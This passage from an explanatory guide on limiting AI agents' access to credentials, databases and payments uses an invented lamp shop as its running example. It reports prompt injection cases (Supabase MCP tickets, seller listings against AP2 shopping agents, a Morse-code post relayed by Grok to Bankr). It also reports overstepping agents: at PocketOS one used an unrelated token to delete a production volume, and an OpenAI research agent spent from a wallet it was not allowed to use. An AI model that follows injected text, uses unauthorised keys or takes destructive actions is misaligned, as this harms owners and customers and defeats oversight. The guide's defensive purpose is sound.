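Workload identity removes the need for a stored secret. The cloud platform that runs the agent can already identify which program it started on which machine. When the agent needs access, its software requests a temporary credential from a service that the platform provides on that machine. The credential either opens the target system directly or is a signed statement that the software can exchange for a token there. The developer has no key to paste into a settings file, so none can leak from it. Infobae reports that Microsoft calls its version managed identities and recommends them wherever a service supports them. For applications that can't yet switch, Microsoft advises rotating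 credentials and limiting how long they last.

Workload identity works only where the target system trusts the platform. The lamp shop could probably use it for a database that its own cloud provider runs, but an outside payment service may accept only a static key.

Workload identity also covers the whole machine or program, so hostile code running there can request credentials too. Microsoft (2026) analysed malicious software packages with names that imitated genuine ones. They contained code to request an Amazon machine's temporary credentials from the platform and to search Amazon's store of secrets in more than 16 regions. Barracuda's intruder collected credentials from the same kind of service. Giving the agent its own identity with few permissions reduces the loss.

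Anyone who holds one of these keys can still use it. Biometric Update reports that NIST has warned that static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens don't prove who is presenting them. Tying a token to a private key addresses this, and the two common ways to do it are DPoP and mutual TLS. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too. The server then accepts the token only over a connection that uses the client certificate the token is tied to.

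Binding a token to a private key can stop even the first use of a stolen token, which a short life seldom does. The machine in Tokyo read credentials from a file and tried them from its own address. If the file had held only a bound token, the attempt would have failed no matter how quickly it was made. But the private key must be stored outside that file, ideally in hardware that can sign with the key without releasing it.

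Binding takes more work than the other options because every service that accepts the token has to check the proof. With mutual TLS, any proxy that ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the service has to pass on the client's certificate. With DPoP, an intruder inside the agent's software can have it sign proofs dated in the future and use them elsewhere later. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a value the server issued recently.

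The invented shop has four keys left after deleting the deployment token, and no single method suits them all.

| Key | Choice | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | 15-minute tokens through workload identity | Ask for new tokens from the agent's server |
| Payment key | Static key, replaced every month | Use a copy until the next replacement |
| Helpdesk grant | One-hour access tokens, as now | Steal the refresh token |
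| Team chat token | Static key, replaced every month, for posting in one channel | Post in that channel |

The payment key is the most worrying of these, since it can be used to pay out money and the shop can't shorten its life much without the payment service's help. The finance manager could at least ask whether the service can refuse requests from any address but the shop's.

### An agent that can renew its own access

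None of these methods removes an attacker who is still inside the agent. An agent that works through the night has to be able to get its next key without a person's help, so whoever controls the agent can get that key too. Rotation puts the new key in the settings the attacker is already reading. After an attacker takes over a program, the platform still confirms the program's identity, and the program still signs proofs. If METR's agent had held a 15-minute key, the attacker could have returned to the dashboard for a new one whenever the old one expired, until somebody closed the dashboard.

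A stolen refresh token has the same effect remotely. The lamp shop's helpdesk issues access tokens that last an hour, but the agent's token store also holds the refresh token, and the grant has no expiry date. A thief who takes the refresh token, and the application's secret if the helpdesk requires one, can get a new access token every hour, or 504 over 21 days.

Hardt's OAuth standard describes a partial remedy, in which the server issues a new refresh token each time one is used and cancels the old one. If a thief and the agent both hold the same refresh token, one of them will eventually present it after the other has used it. The server can then detect that the token was copied and withdraw the grant. At the lamp shop, detection could take up to an hour after the thief's first renewal, because the agent renews only when its access token expires. If the shop has switched the agent off,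 the copy may never be detected. The shop can also move the refresh token into a credential broker, where the agent can't reach it.

A thief may not need to renew a stolen token if it gives access to longer-lived keys. For example, a thief with a 15-minute token that can read a vault of static keys can copy those keys and use them after the token expires. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft's incident responders found attackers collected additional credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account.

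The thief can also create a key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that Storm-0940 routinely keeps its access by adding its own credentials to applications the victim already trusts. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated a version of this with AI agents in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. A company can create many Entra agents from one template, called a blueprint, and an attacker who adds a credential to a compromised blueprint can sign in as any agent created from it, including those in other organisations.

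A policy that caps the lifetime of new credentials would block secrets like the ones Huntress found, which were valid until 2028. But an attacker with top administrator rights could change the policy, so denying agents the power to create credentials is safer. The lamp shop's agent has no reason to issue a key in any of its systems, so none of its keys should let it do so, even for 15 minutes.

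## Limit what an agent can do in a database

Short-lived access does little to protect the invented shop's 200,000 customer records unless the shop also limits what the agent can do inside the database. The database can enforce many of the useful limits itself, on every query, regardless of what text led the model to send it.

### An account with few permissions

The agent needs its own database account. If it shares the website's account, it gets every permission the website needs, and the shop can't lock it out without taking the website down. *Security and guardrails*, documentation from the database vendor Exasol, advises customers to create a separate user for an AI assistant and to avoid administrative or personal accounts. But a separate account restricts nothing by itself. If a developer copies the website's permissions to it, a thief gets as much access as before.

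The account should be read-only by default, so that a steered agent can't wipe the order history or alter a delivery address. It can still read every customer's details and, if it has a tool for sending email, send them to a stranger. The only change the shop's agent needs to make is to mark an order as refunded after paying. PostgreSQL lets an administrator grant permission to change a single column, so the agent doesn't need the right to edit whole orders. An attacker could still use that permission to mark the wrong orders as refunded.

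The administrator can also name the tables that the account may read. The shop's agent needs customers and orders, but not staff salaries or a table of keys for other services. In an example from Tansive, a small software project, a support role can read, add and change rows in the ticket and message tables but can't touch any others. To hide part of a table, the administrator can create a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, and give the agent access to that instead. A view of the shop's customers might include names and addresses but leave out phone numbers and dates of birth. A thief would then get less information about each customer, but would still get records for all 200,000.

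Limiting an agent to named tables also protects tables created later. An account that can read every table can read each new one too, whatever it contains. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, used to open new tables automatically to programs that query a database over the web. In April it announced that developers would have to open each new table themselves, and that this would apply to all projects from 30 October (Supabase, 2026).

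### Row-level security, and keys that ignore it

With row-level security, the database itself filters rows by customer. The administrator writes a rule, called a policy, that shows an order only if its customer number matches the customer being served. If the agent asks for every order in the table, it gets only that customer's orders. If a scammer gives the agent another customer's order number, the agent can't retrieve that order.

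The filter works only if it uses the correct customer number. Some set-ups keep that number in a session setting, which an agent that can write its own database queries may be able to change. The shop's software should set the number from the customer's verified identity and give the agent a few fixed queries to fill in. A PostgreSQL view may also show the agent rows that a policy would have hidden, because it reads with its creator's permissions unless the administrator sets it to use the caller's.

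Administrative accounts are usually exempt from the filter. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis, an AI security company, showed how an agent using one could leak private data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes their scenario. A company keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database, and a developer asks Cursor, an AI coding tool, to list the latest ones. Cursor connects through Supabase's MCP server with an administrative key that bypasses row-level security. One ticket contains a prompt injection with instructions to read a private table of tokens for other services and add the contents to the ticket. If the agent follows them, the customer who wrote the ticket can read the tokens.

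The customer's account could only create tickets and messages. According to *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by the security vendor Pomerium, even the support staff could not access the sensitive tables. The customer could reach those tables only because the ticket went to an agent with more access than the staff who normally answer tickets.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP and that row-level security had stayed fully in force. The company wrote that MCP did not "bypass" it, although the server could run with higher privileges, as it had here. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but a customer's data can still leak that way. The owner has to change the agent's key, because the key was exempt from every row-level security policy and better policies would not have helped.

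Supabase first tried to make the model more careful by wrapping query results in a warning not to follow any instructions inside them. It tested this on weaker models and also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". It now tells developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of real customers. It also recommends that a person approve every tool call, but warns that people will tire of doing so.

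Read-only mode would have stopped the attack at a different point. The agent could still have read the tokens, but it couldn't have written them into the ticket. But Willison considers the risk enormous even in read-only mode. An agent that can also send email or open web pages can pass on what it reads that way.

Supabase has since made narrower access tokens available. Until August 2026, a personal access token could do anything its owner's account could, across every project, according to Supabase (2026). Since 6 October, all customers can limit a token to certain projects and permissions. These tokens also work with the MCP server, where most tools now require a specific permission. The company also released previews of a tester that shows which row-level policies apply to a given role, and of temporary database access that lasts up to 90 days.

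Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* explains that developers can still create a token with full access, which will cover even projects they join later. Logging in to the command-line tool through a browser creates a full-access token. A token's permissions don't limit commands that connect with the database password. Supabase recommends setting the MCP server to read-only and restricting it to one project, but a developer who configures it by hand has to add both settings.

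The lamp shop can't follow the advice to keep agents away from production data, because its agent exists to look up real orders. Supabase advises against giving customers its MCP server, since the server works with a developer's permissions. A customer who can email the shop's agent nearly has that access. The shop should avoid any tool that runs whatever query the model writes, and instead build a lookup tool with its own database account, a few fixed queries and a filter that limits results to the customer whose ticket is open.

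### How many customers each design exposes

An intruder with the full-access password can copy all 200,000 customer records at once. If the database lets the agent read only the record of the customer whose ticket is open, an intruder who controls the agent has to wait for customers to write in. At 500 tickets a day for 21 days, that exposes at most 500 × 21 = 10,500 customers, about 5% of the total, and fewer if some people write more than once.

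| Time until the shop notices | Customers exposed with the full password | Customers exposed with access limited to the open ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200,000 | About 21 |
| 1 day | 200,000 | 500 |
| 7 days | 200,000 | 3,500 |
| 21 days | 200,000 | 10,500 |

The filter also makes early detection more useful. Without it, an intruder who has the password can copy every customer's record in a few minutes, so noticing the intruder after an hour instead of three weeks protects nobody. With the filter, each day sooner that the intruder is noticed protects up to 500 customers. An outsider who only steers the agent through one email gets even less, because the database shows the agent only that outsider's own record.

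These figures assume a normal volume of tickets. If the shop identifies customers only by the sender's email address, an attacker can forge addresses and open thousands of tickets in other people's names. Requiring the customer to log in before the agent can open a record prevents this. If that check fails, a daily cap enforced by the shop's software limits the damage. With a cap of 1,000 customers a day, twice the normal number, an attacker can reach at most 21,000 in 21 days.

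Capping the rows each query returns gives weaker protection. At 100 rows a query, an attacker can copy the 200,000-row customer table with 2,000 queries, which takes 33 minutes at one query a second. If the agent can write its own queries, the attacker may need fewer, because a single query can combine hundreds of records into one long row. The software should therefore also cap the size of each answer and the total amount of data returned each day.

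A limit on query time mainly keeps the database available. It stops a badly written query from running for an hour and slowing the website, but a fast query can still return a lot of data within the limit. PostgreSQL also lets users change their own time limit, which is another reason to restrict the agent to fixed queries.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A limited database account does not protect the data if the agent can find another key that can delete the storage that holds it. This happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicles for car rental firms.

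PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the production database. The agent searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

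The founder, Crane, wrote in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that nobody there knew it could delete storage. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy the company could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

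Crane is a good witness to all of this, but he had to infer from the outside how Railway's systems worked. He wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that the backups were stored in the deleted volume. The second claim is supported by Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

Railway's reply confirms that the token was valid and that its API deleted the volume immediately, with no way for the customer to undo it. But in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes the other details, saying that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, though Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice clear. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another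 site.

Crane's complaint about tokens is still partly valid. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they give access to. He mentions control over individual permissions only for outside applications that connect through OAuth. So a token limited to PocketOS's live project, where its web domains presumably were, might still have been able to delete that project's storage. A token limited to the staging environment would have been safer if the volume belonged only to production.

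When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model composes such an answer afterwards from the conversation. It is better evidence that the model had received the rules, because Crane recognised them from Cursor's instructions and his own project's. The rule the agent quoted against destructive actions was about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and did not mention a hosting provider's storage. A clearer rule might have worked better, but PocketOS had no control that would have stopped the request if the model ignored the rule.

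Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back, though the incident did disrupt the car rental firms. Early coverage, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describes a three-month gap because it appeared before the recovery.

Railway also changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can cancel them in the meantime. Its dashboard already worked this way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway therefore knew about the difference, and had documented it, before the agent's deletion at PocketOS drew wide attention to it.

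The delay does not protect against commands run inside the database. Another customer accidentally emptied a live database with such a command and asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. An owner needs both a delay at the hosting provider and a database account that can't delete tables.

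### Approval and locks

Crane wants providers to make destructive actions require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving by email or text message. An agent that can send the deletion request can probably also type the name, so approval by email or text is better, provided the agent can't read the message. The lamp shop's agent reads the support mailbox, so the shop must not send confirmations there. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, the agent can pass the request to an employee, who checks it and deletes the record with their own login.

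A deletion lock on a cloud resource makes the provider refuse to delete it until somebody removes the lock, even if the caller's key would otherwise allow the deletion. Because the lock is set on the resource itself, it can stop a thief with a copied key, while an approval step in the agent's software doesn't.

Evidence that locks help comes from an attack in early June 2026 on one organisation's account in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) attributes the attack to a group that the security company Sysdig had already linked to a ransomware attack run by an AI agent. The attackers used two compromised service principals, which were ordinary service accounts for applications rather than identities made for AI agents (Biometric Update, *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*). The case is still relevant because agents often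 use the same kind of account with the same broad permissions.

One account ran more than 300 successful operations over about 15 and a half hours to list what the organisation had. The other attempted more than 150 deletions and credential thefts within 35 minutes, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts during its main burst of about seven minutes. Most of the targeted storage accounts were gone afterwards, along with a key vault and some application services. The service principal's roles allowed all of this.

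Resource locks and deletion protection on the storage blocked some of the operations even though the key was far too broad, but the published accounts don't give the number blocked. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that every attempt to delete the organisation's SQL databases failed because the attackers used an unsupported version of the interface. The databases survived by luck, since the AI agent in Microsoft's five-minute key vault theft quickly corrected the same kind of mistake.

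Narrower roles would have limited the damage earlier, and faster revocation might have too. According to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*, an employee had posted the secret for one of the two accounts in a public GitHub issue. Somebody later edited the post, but the secret remained visible in its edit history. Microsoft couldn't establish whether the attackers got it there.

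A resource lock is useful only if the stolen credential can't remove it, and the Storm-3168 attackers targeted the recovery locks as well. One of the compromised accounts held Azure's standard Contributor role, which can delete most resources but, unlike an administrator role, can't remove resource locks. In 2025, a different group, Storm-0501, took over top administrator accounts and tried to remove locks and other protections before deleting data, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* reports that the group encrypted the data instead where it couldn't remove the protections.

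Some protections work even if an attacker has the administrator's key. In November 2026, Microsoft previewed one for identities in Entra, including the service principals that agents use. It blocks permanent deletion for seven days, and nobody can switch it off once it is on (Help Net Security, *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion*, 2026). An attacker can still delete the identity reversibly, which stops any service that relies on it until an administrator restores it. The feature doesn't cover databases, but a fixed delay on deleting backups would protect them in a similar way.

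The lamp shop can put a deletion lock on its database server and allow only an administrator account that no program uses to remove it. The lock doesn't stop someone from deleting the rows in the database, so the shop also needs a backup in a separate account that none of the agent's keys can access.

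## Limit what an agent can spend

The invented shop can restore deleted records from a backup, but not money its support agent has paid out.

### What changes when a key moves money

Some payments are much harder to undo than others. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, and the bank may return the money. Nobody can reverse an ordinary cryptocurrency transfer, so the victim gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. If the lamp shop refunds the wrong customer, it can ask for the money back but may not get it.

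Fraud checks also work less well when software is paying. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes AP2, a payment protocol Google designed for agents, notes that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. 3-D Secure, which lets a bank ask the cardholder to confirm an online payment, relies on this assumption. The payment processor Worldpay does not offer 3-D Secure for card payments made through AI agents.

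A payment key may also allow much more than the agent's job requires. A processor's full secret key typically lets its holder charge customers, refund them, read their records and pay money out to bank accounts. Payouts are especially dangerous because they can go straight to an account a thief controls. A refund usually goes back to the card that paid, so a thief profits mainly from refunds on purchases that they or an accomplice made.

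### Restricted keys and refund caps

Some payment processors, including Stripe, let a business create a restricted key that works only for selected operations. Someone who steals a key restricted to refunds, or manipulates the agent that holds it, can't use it to make payouts or download the customer list. But these restrictions usually limit the type of operation, not the amount. The lamp shop's payment key can only issue refunds, but it can refund every past charge that is still eligible for one.

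The shop normally pays 30 refunds a day, averaging $40, for a total of $1,200. Suppose it caps refunds at $100 each and $2,000 a day.

| Time until the shop notices misuse | Most it can refund with the caps | Most it can refund without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | Every refundable past charge |
| 7 days | $14,000 | Every refundable past charge |
| 21 days | $42,000 | Every refundable past charge |

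If each of the 200,000 customers had bought one $40 lamp recently enough for a refund, the uncapped loss could reach $8 million.

The capped figures include honest refunds, which would normally come to $25,200 over 21 days. If customers keep getting those refunds, fraud can add at most $16,800. Fraud can reach the full $42,000 only by using up the cap every day before any honest refund goes through. Customers would then complain, and the shop would probably notice well before the end of the 21 days.

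A lower cap would reduce the loss but delay more legitimate refunds. Suppose every refund is for $40 and refunds arrive independently, at an average of 30 a day. Legitimate refunds would then exceed $2,000 on about one day in 3,400, or roughly once in nine years. They would exceed $1,600 on about one day in 31, and a cap that low would only reduce the 21-day limit to $33,600. Real refunds cluster, because one bad batch of lamps can produce dozens in a day. An employee, but not the agent, should therefore be able to raise the cap temporarily.

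The $100 cap works best if the software also pays only one refund per order and never refunds more than the customer paid. A swindler would then need at least 20 orders to use up the daily cap.

If only the agent's refund tool enforces these caps, a thief with a copy of the key can bypass them. To prevent that, the payment service has to enforce the caps, or the shop has to keep the key on a separate server that counts refunds and that the agent can't change.

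### Tokens that work for one purchase

A shopping agent has the opposite job from the lamp shop's agent, because it spends a customer's money. Giving it the customer's card number would let anyone who stole the number try it at other shops. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* avoids this with a token that works for a single purchase:

1. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and chooses something to buy.
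2. OpenAI sends the card details to the seller's payment processor, along with an allowance that names the seller, the checkout session, the currency, the maximum amount and an expiry time.
3. The processor stores the details and returns a token tied to that allowance.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the seller, which uses it to take the payment.

Stripe's shared payment token was the first implementation compatible with the specification. According to Stripe, the token never reveals the card number, and the agent sets its maximum to the transaction total. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a similar single-use token. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay in instalments, were using Stripe's tokens.

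A thief gains little from such a token, because it can pay only one seller, for one checkout, up to a fixed amount. Someone who manipulates the agent faces the same limits but may be able to influence how they are set. If a scammer persuades the agent to buy a $90 lamp from a dishonest seller, the processor will issue a valid $90 token for that seller. The buyer then has to spot the problem before approving the purchase.

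The company that runs the shopping agent still has a powerful key to protect. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* gives an example in which the platform uses its secret key to request a token for a saved payment method. Someone who stole that key could request more tokens, so the model should have no access to it. The same request can include an option to reuse the payment method while the customer is present. An owner who wants single-use tokens should leave that option off.

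These tokens would not help the lamp shop's support agent. OpenAI leaves refunds and disputed charges to the seller and its processor, so the shop still needs a refund key and caps.

### Mandates that record what the user approved

A token limits a payment but doesn't prove that the buyer agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds that proof with mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

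When the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps:

1. The shopping agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the seller and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Each contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the seller's signed record.
3. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the purchase to the user and obtains a signed approval.
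4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The seller checks that the checkout mandate matches the basket it signed, then takes the payment.

The user can also authorise a purchase in advance, such as a pair of shoes if the price drops below $100. To do this, the user signs open mandates, which name the agent's public key and set constraints such as a price range, a list of sellers or a total budget. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates for that purchase with its private key. The seller and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the user's constraints.

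A thief can't use a closed mandate for a different basket, because the hash won't match. To use an open mandate, the thief also needs the agent's private key, and even then is still bound by the mandate's constraints.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on the constraints to limit the loss, which works only if somebody sets them. A limit on each purchase doesn't cap total spending unless somebody keeps count. An agent with a $100 limit could spend $500 by signing mandates for five sellers at once. The protocol tells agents not to do this, but it only permits, and does not require, payment companies to reject overlapping mandates. An owner should therefore ask the payment company whether it enforces a running total.

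A mandate can later serve as evidence of what the user approved, but AP2 leaves the details of resolving disputes to others. The signature also doesn't show whether the agent gave the user accurate information.

### Card networks and cryptocurrency wallets

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard introduced their own schemes for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both build on network tokens, which stand in for card numbers and can be restricted or cancelled by the card network. In its specification, OpenAI prefers network tokens to real card numbers. A restricted token reduces the harm from theft but can't show whether an agent chose the right product.

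Mastercard also has a system called Verifiable Intent, which records what a user authorised. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), it helps settle disputes but does not prevent a bad purchase.

Whoever holds the private key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can transfer everything in it. Some wallets are instead controlled by a program on the blockchain, which can enforce a daily limit or a list of permitted recipients. These rules apply to a thief as well as to an agent that has been manipulated, as long as the agent's key can't change them. The simplest protection is to keep little money in the wallet and top it up from another one whose key the agent doesn't have.

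| Design | If a thief copies the credential | If an outsider steers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full secret key | No limit on operations or amounts | Only the limits in the owner's software |
| Restricted key | Selected operations, usually for any amount | The same, plus any limits in the owner's software |
| One-purchase token | One checkout, up to a fixed amount | The same limits, but possibly for the wrong purchase |
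| AP2 mandate, user present | Useless for a different basket | The user can refuse, but may have false information |
| AP2 mandate, user absent | Useless without the agent's private key | The user's constraints, if there are any |
| Card-network token | Whatever restrictions the network enforces | The same restrictions, with no check on the choice |
| Wallet with limits on the blockchain | The wallet's limits | The wallet's limits |

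### How researchers misled shopping agents

Researchers have tested several attacks on AP2 shopping agents, and none required forging a signature. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta built an agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to find outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with normal listings, it made no unexpected recommendations. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In ten more trials, they posed as a dishonest user and asked for other people's data, and the agent exposed it twice. With so few trials, the second attack's true success rate could be from about 6% to 51%.

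Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the sample shopping agent that Google publishes with AP2 version 0.2. The attacker was a dishonest seller who could write anything in a product listing.

| What the seller's text made the agent do | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Create a basket that did not match the listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
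| Recommend a more expensive product because of a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73%) |

The first two rates come from the last of three rounds, in which the researchers improved the wording each time. In the first round, the same attacks succeeded 32% and 14% of the time. The last-round rates therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against these small models, not how often a first attempt works.

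The false claim is the hardest of the three to block because it contains no instruction. The listing might state that the seller has discontinued the cheaper product and that the expensive one replaces it. The agent then recommends the expensive product at its advertised price. Even if the basket is shown correctly, the user may approve it because the agent has passed on the false claim.

The success rate for false claims ranged from 23% to 73% across 17 Google models, and was 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The more capable Google models weren't reliably safer.

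How the text reached the agent also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the researchers' strongest claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all twelve trials when the assistant read it on a web page. An owner should therefore test an agent with text placed where the agent will find it in use.

The sample agent for purchases with the user present had no constraints in its mandates. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's checks to successful attacks on 27 models to see what constraints would have caught. A list of permitted sellers blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling allowed all 597 baskets with an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed. A ceiling just above the cheaper product's price would stop the agent from buying a more expensive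 one, but a generous budget would not.

The researchers also built a defence that compares the basket with what the seller displayed. It catches extra items and altered prices, but it accepted all 68 baskets in which a false claim had led the agent to choose a genuine, more expensive product. A second defence, which asks the user to confirm any choice that costs more than the cheapest match, flagged all 68. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product where the user had given no budget, but none of the eight where the user had given one. A budget therefore saves the user unnecessary questions as well as limiting the loss.

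Neither a budget nor a mandate prevents the payment-method lookup, which happens before a basket exists. The company that holds the payment details has to check that the account belongs to the signed-in user. The researchers reported the flaw through the protocol vendor's bug bounty programme. The vendor accepted it as a moderate-severity bug but had not fixed it when the paper appeared in September 2026.

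These tests used sample agents, and it isn't clear how closely a commercial service would resemble them. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine, so they built their own test systems. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight as high risk and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In one of their designs, the buyer's and seller's agents share an MCP server, so an attacker who controls it can influence both sides of the sale. They rated the threats assuming no added defences, so the ratings help an owner decide what to check first but don't show how likely an attack is.

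### Money that agents have lost

The documented losses from agents' spending involve cryptocurrency, where a single successful instruction can be enough to lose the money. On 18 March 2025, an attacker got into the dashboard controlling AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records that the attacker queued two fraudulent prompts and the agent sent away 55.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $106,200. The maintainer then paused the dashboard and moved the keys, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025).

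The attacker reportedly queued prompts through the operator's own dashboard and did not need to steal the wallet's key. A filter that looks for hostile text in emails or web pages would not have helped. If the wallet itself had enforced a limit of 1 ETH a day, the attacker could have taken at most 1 ETH that day.

An attacker can also steal a wallet's key in transit. Some agents send their requests through a router, an outside service that forwards them to different model providers and can read everything they contain. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers with decoy credentials. Seventeen routers touched decoy Amazon keys, and one drained ETH from a wallet the researchers had set up. The wallet held less than $50, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026).

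One in 428 is a poor estimate of how many routers would steal from a wallet. A careful thief might ignore $50 and wait for more, and the paid routers came from online marketplaces and shopfronts, so they may not represent established providers. Nine routers also inserted malicious code into the responses they returned. A router that can do that might be able to change a payment's destination without seeing a key. Keeping the private key out of the model's input prevents a router from stealing it, and a list of permitted recipients in the wallet can block an altered payment.

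In 2026, a thief took about $200,000 by getting one AI system to give orders to another. Bankr is a trading service that carries out instructions written in ordinary language, including posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* describes how the thief posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order to transfer money from Grok's wallet.

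An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers had not carried the rule over to the new version. Bankr restored the block and advised owners of agent wallets to restrict API keys, permit only known network addresses and turn off commands from replies on X. A Bankr developer said 80% of the money had come back. The hacker might be allowed to keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

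On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It stopped all transactions and promised to repay the losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at at least $170,000. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

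The cause is also uncertain. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, blamed the connection between Grok and Bankr, but he cited an explanation written by Bankr's own bot. One victim suspected the attacker had obtained private keys some other way, and Bankr warned users to check their devices for malware. If the attacker had the keys, blocking Grok's replies would not have stopped the theft, but limits enforced by each wallet could have reduced it.

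An agent may also spend someone else's money with no attacker involved. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a cryptocurrency trading app needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. After failing to get free tokens, it paid from a wallet it had no permission to use (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The model had searched 362 wallet addresses and used a private key to spend the tokens, according to *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

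The financial loss was negligible because the tokens had little or no real value. But a spending limit on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented the loss, because the agent used another person's wallet. Anyone who gives an agent a budget should also keep other funded keys out of its reach and let it stop and report when the money runs out.

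## Control the access given to third-party AI services

When a company connects an outside AI service to its mailbox or customer records, the vendor receives a key to them. The company can limit what the key can access, but the vendor decides where to store it and which of its staff and systems can read it. In 2025 and 2026, attackers stole such keys from two AI vendors and used them to enter other companies' systems.

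### From the consent screen to the vendor's servers

Suppose an employee signs up for an AI service that writes reports from files in the company's Google account. According to Google's guide for developers, the employee approves the requested scopes on a Google page, and Google issues an authorization code that the service exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. The service stores the refresh token, so it can keep opening the files long after the employee has forgotten about the service.

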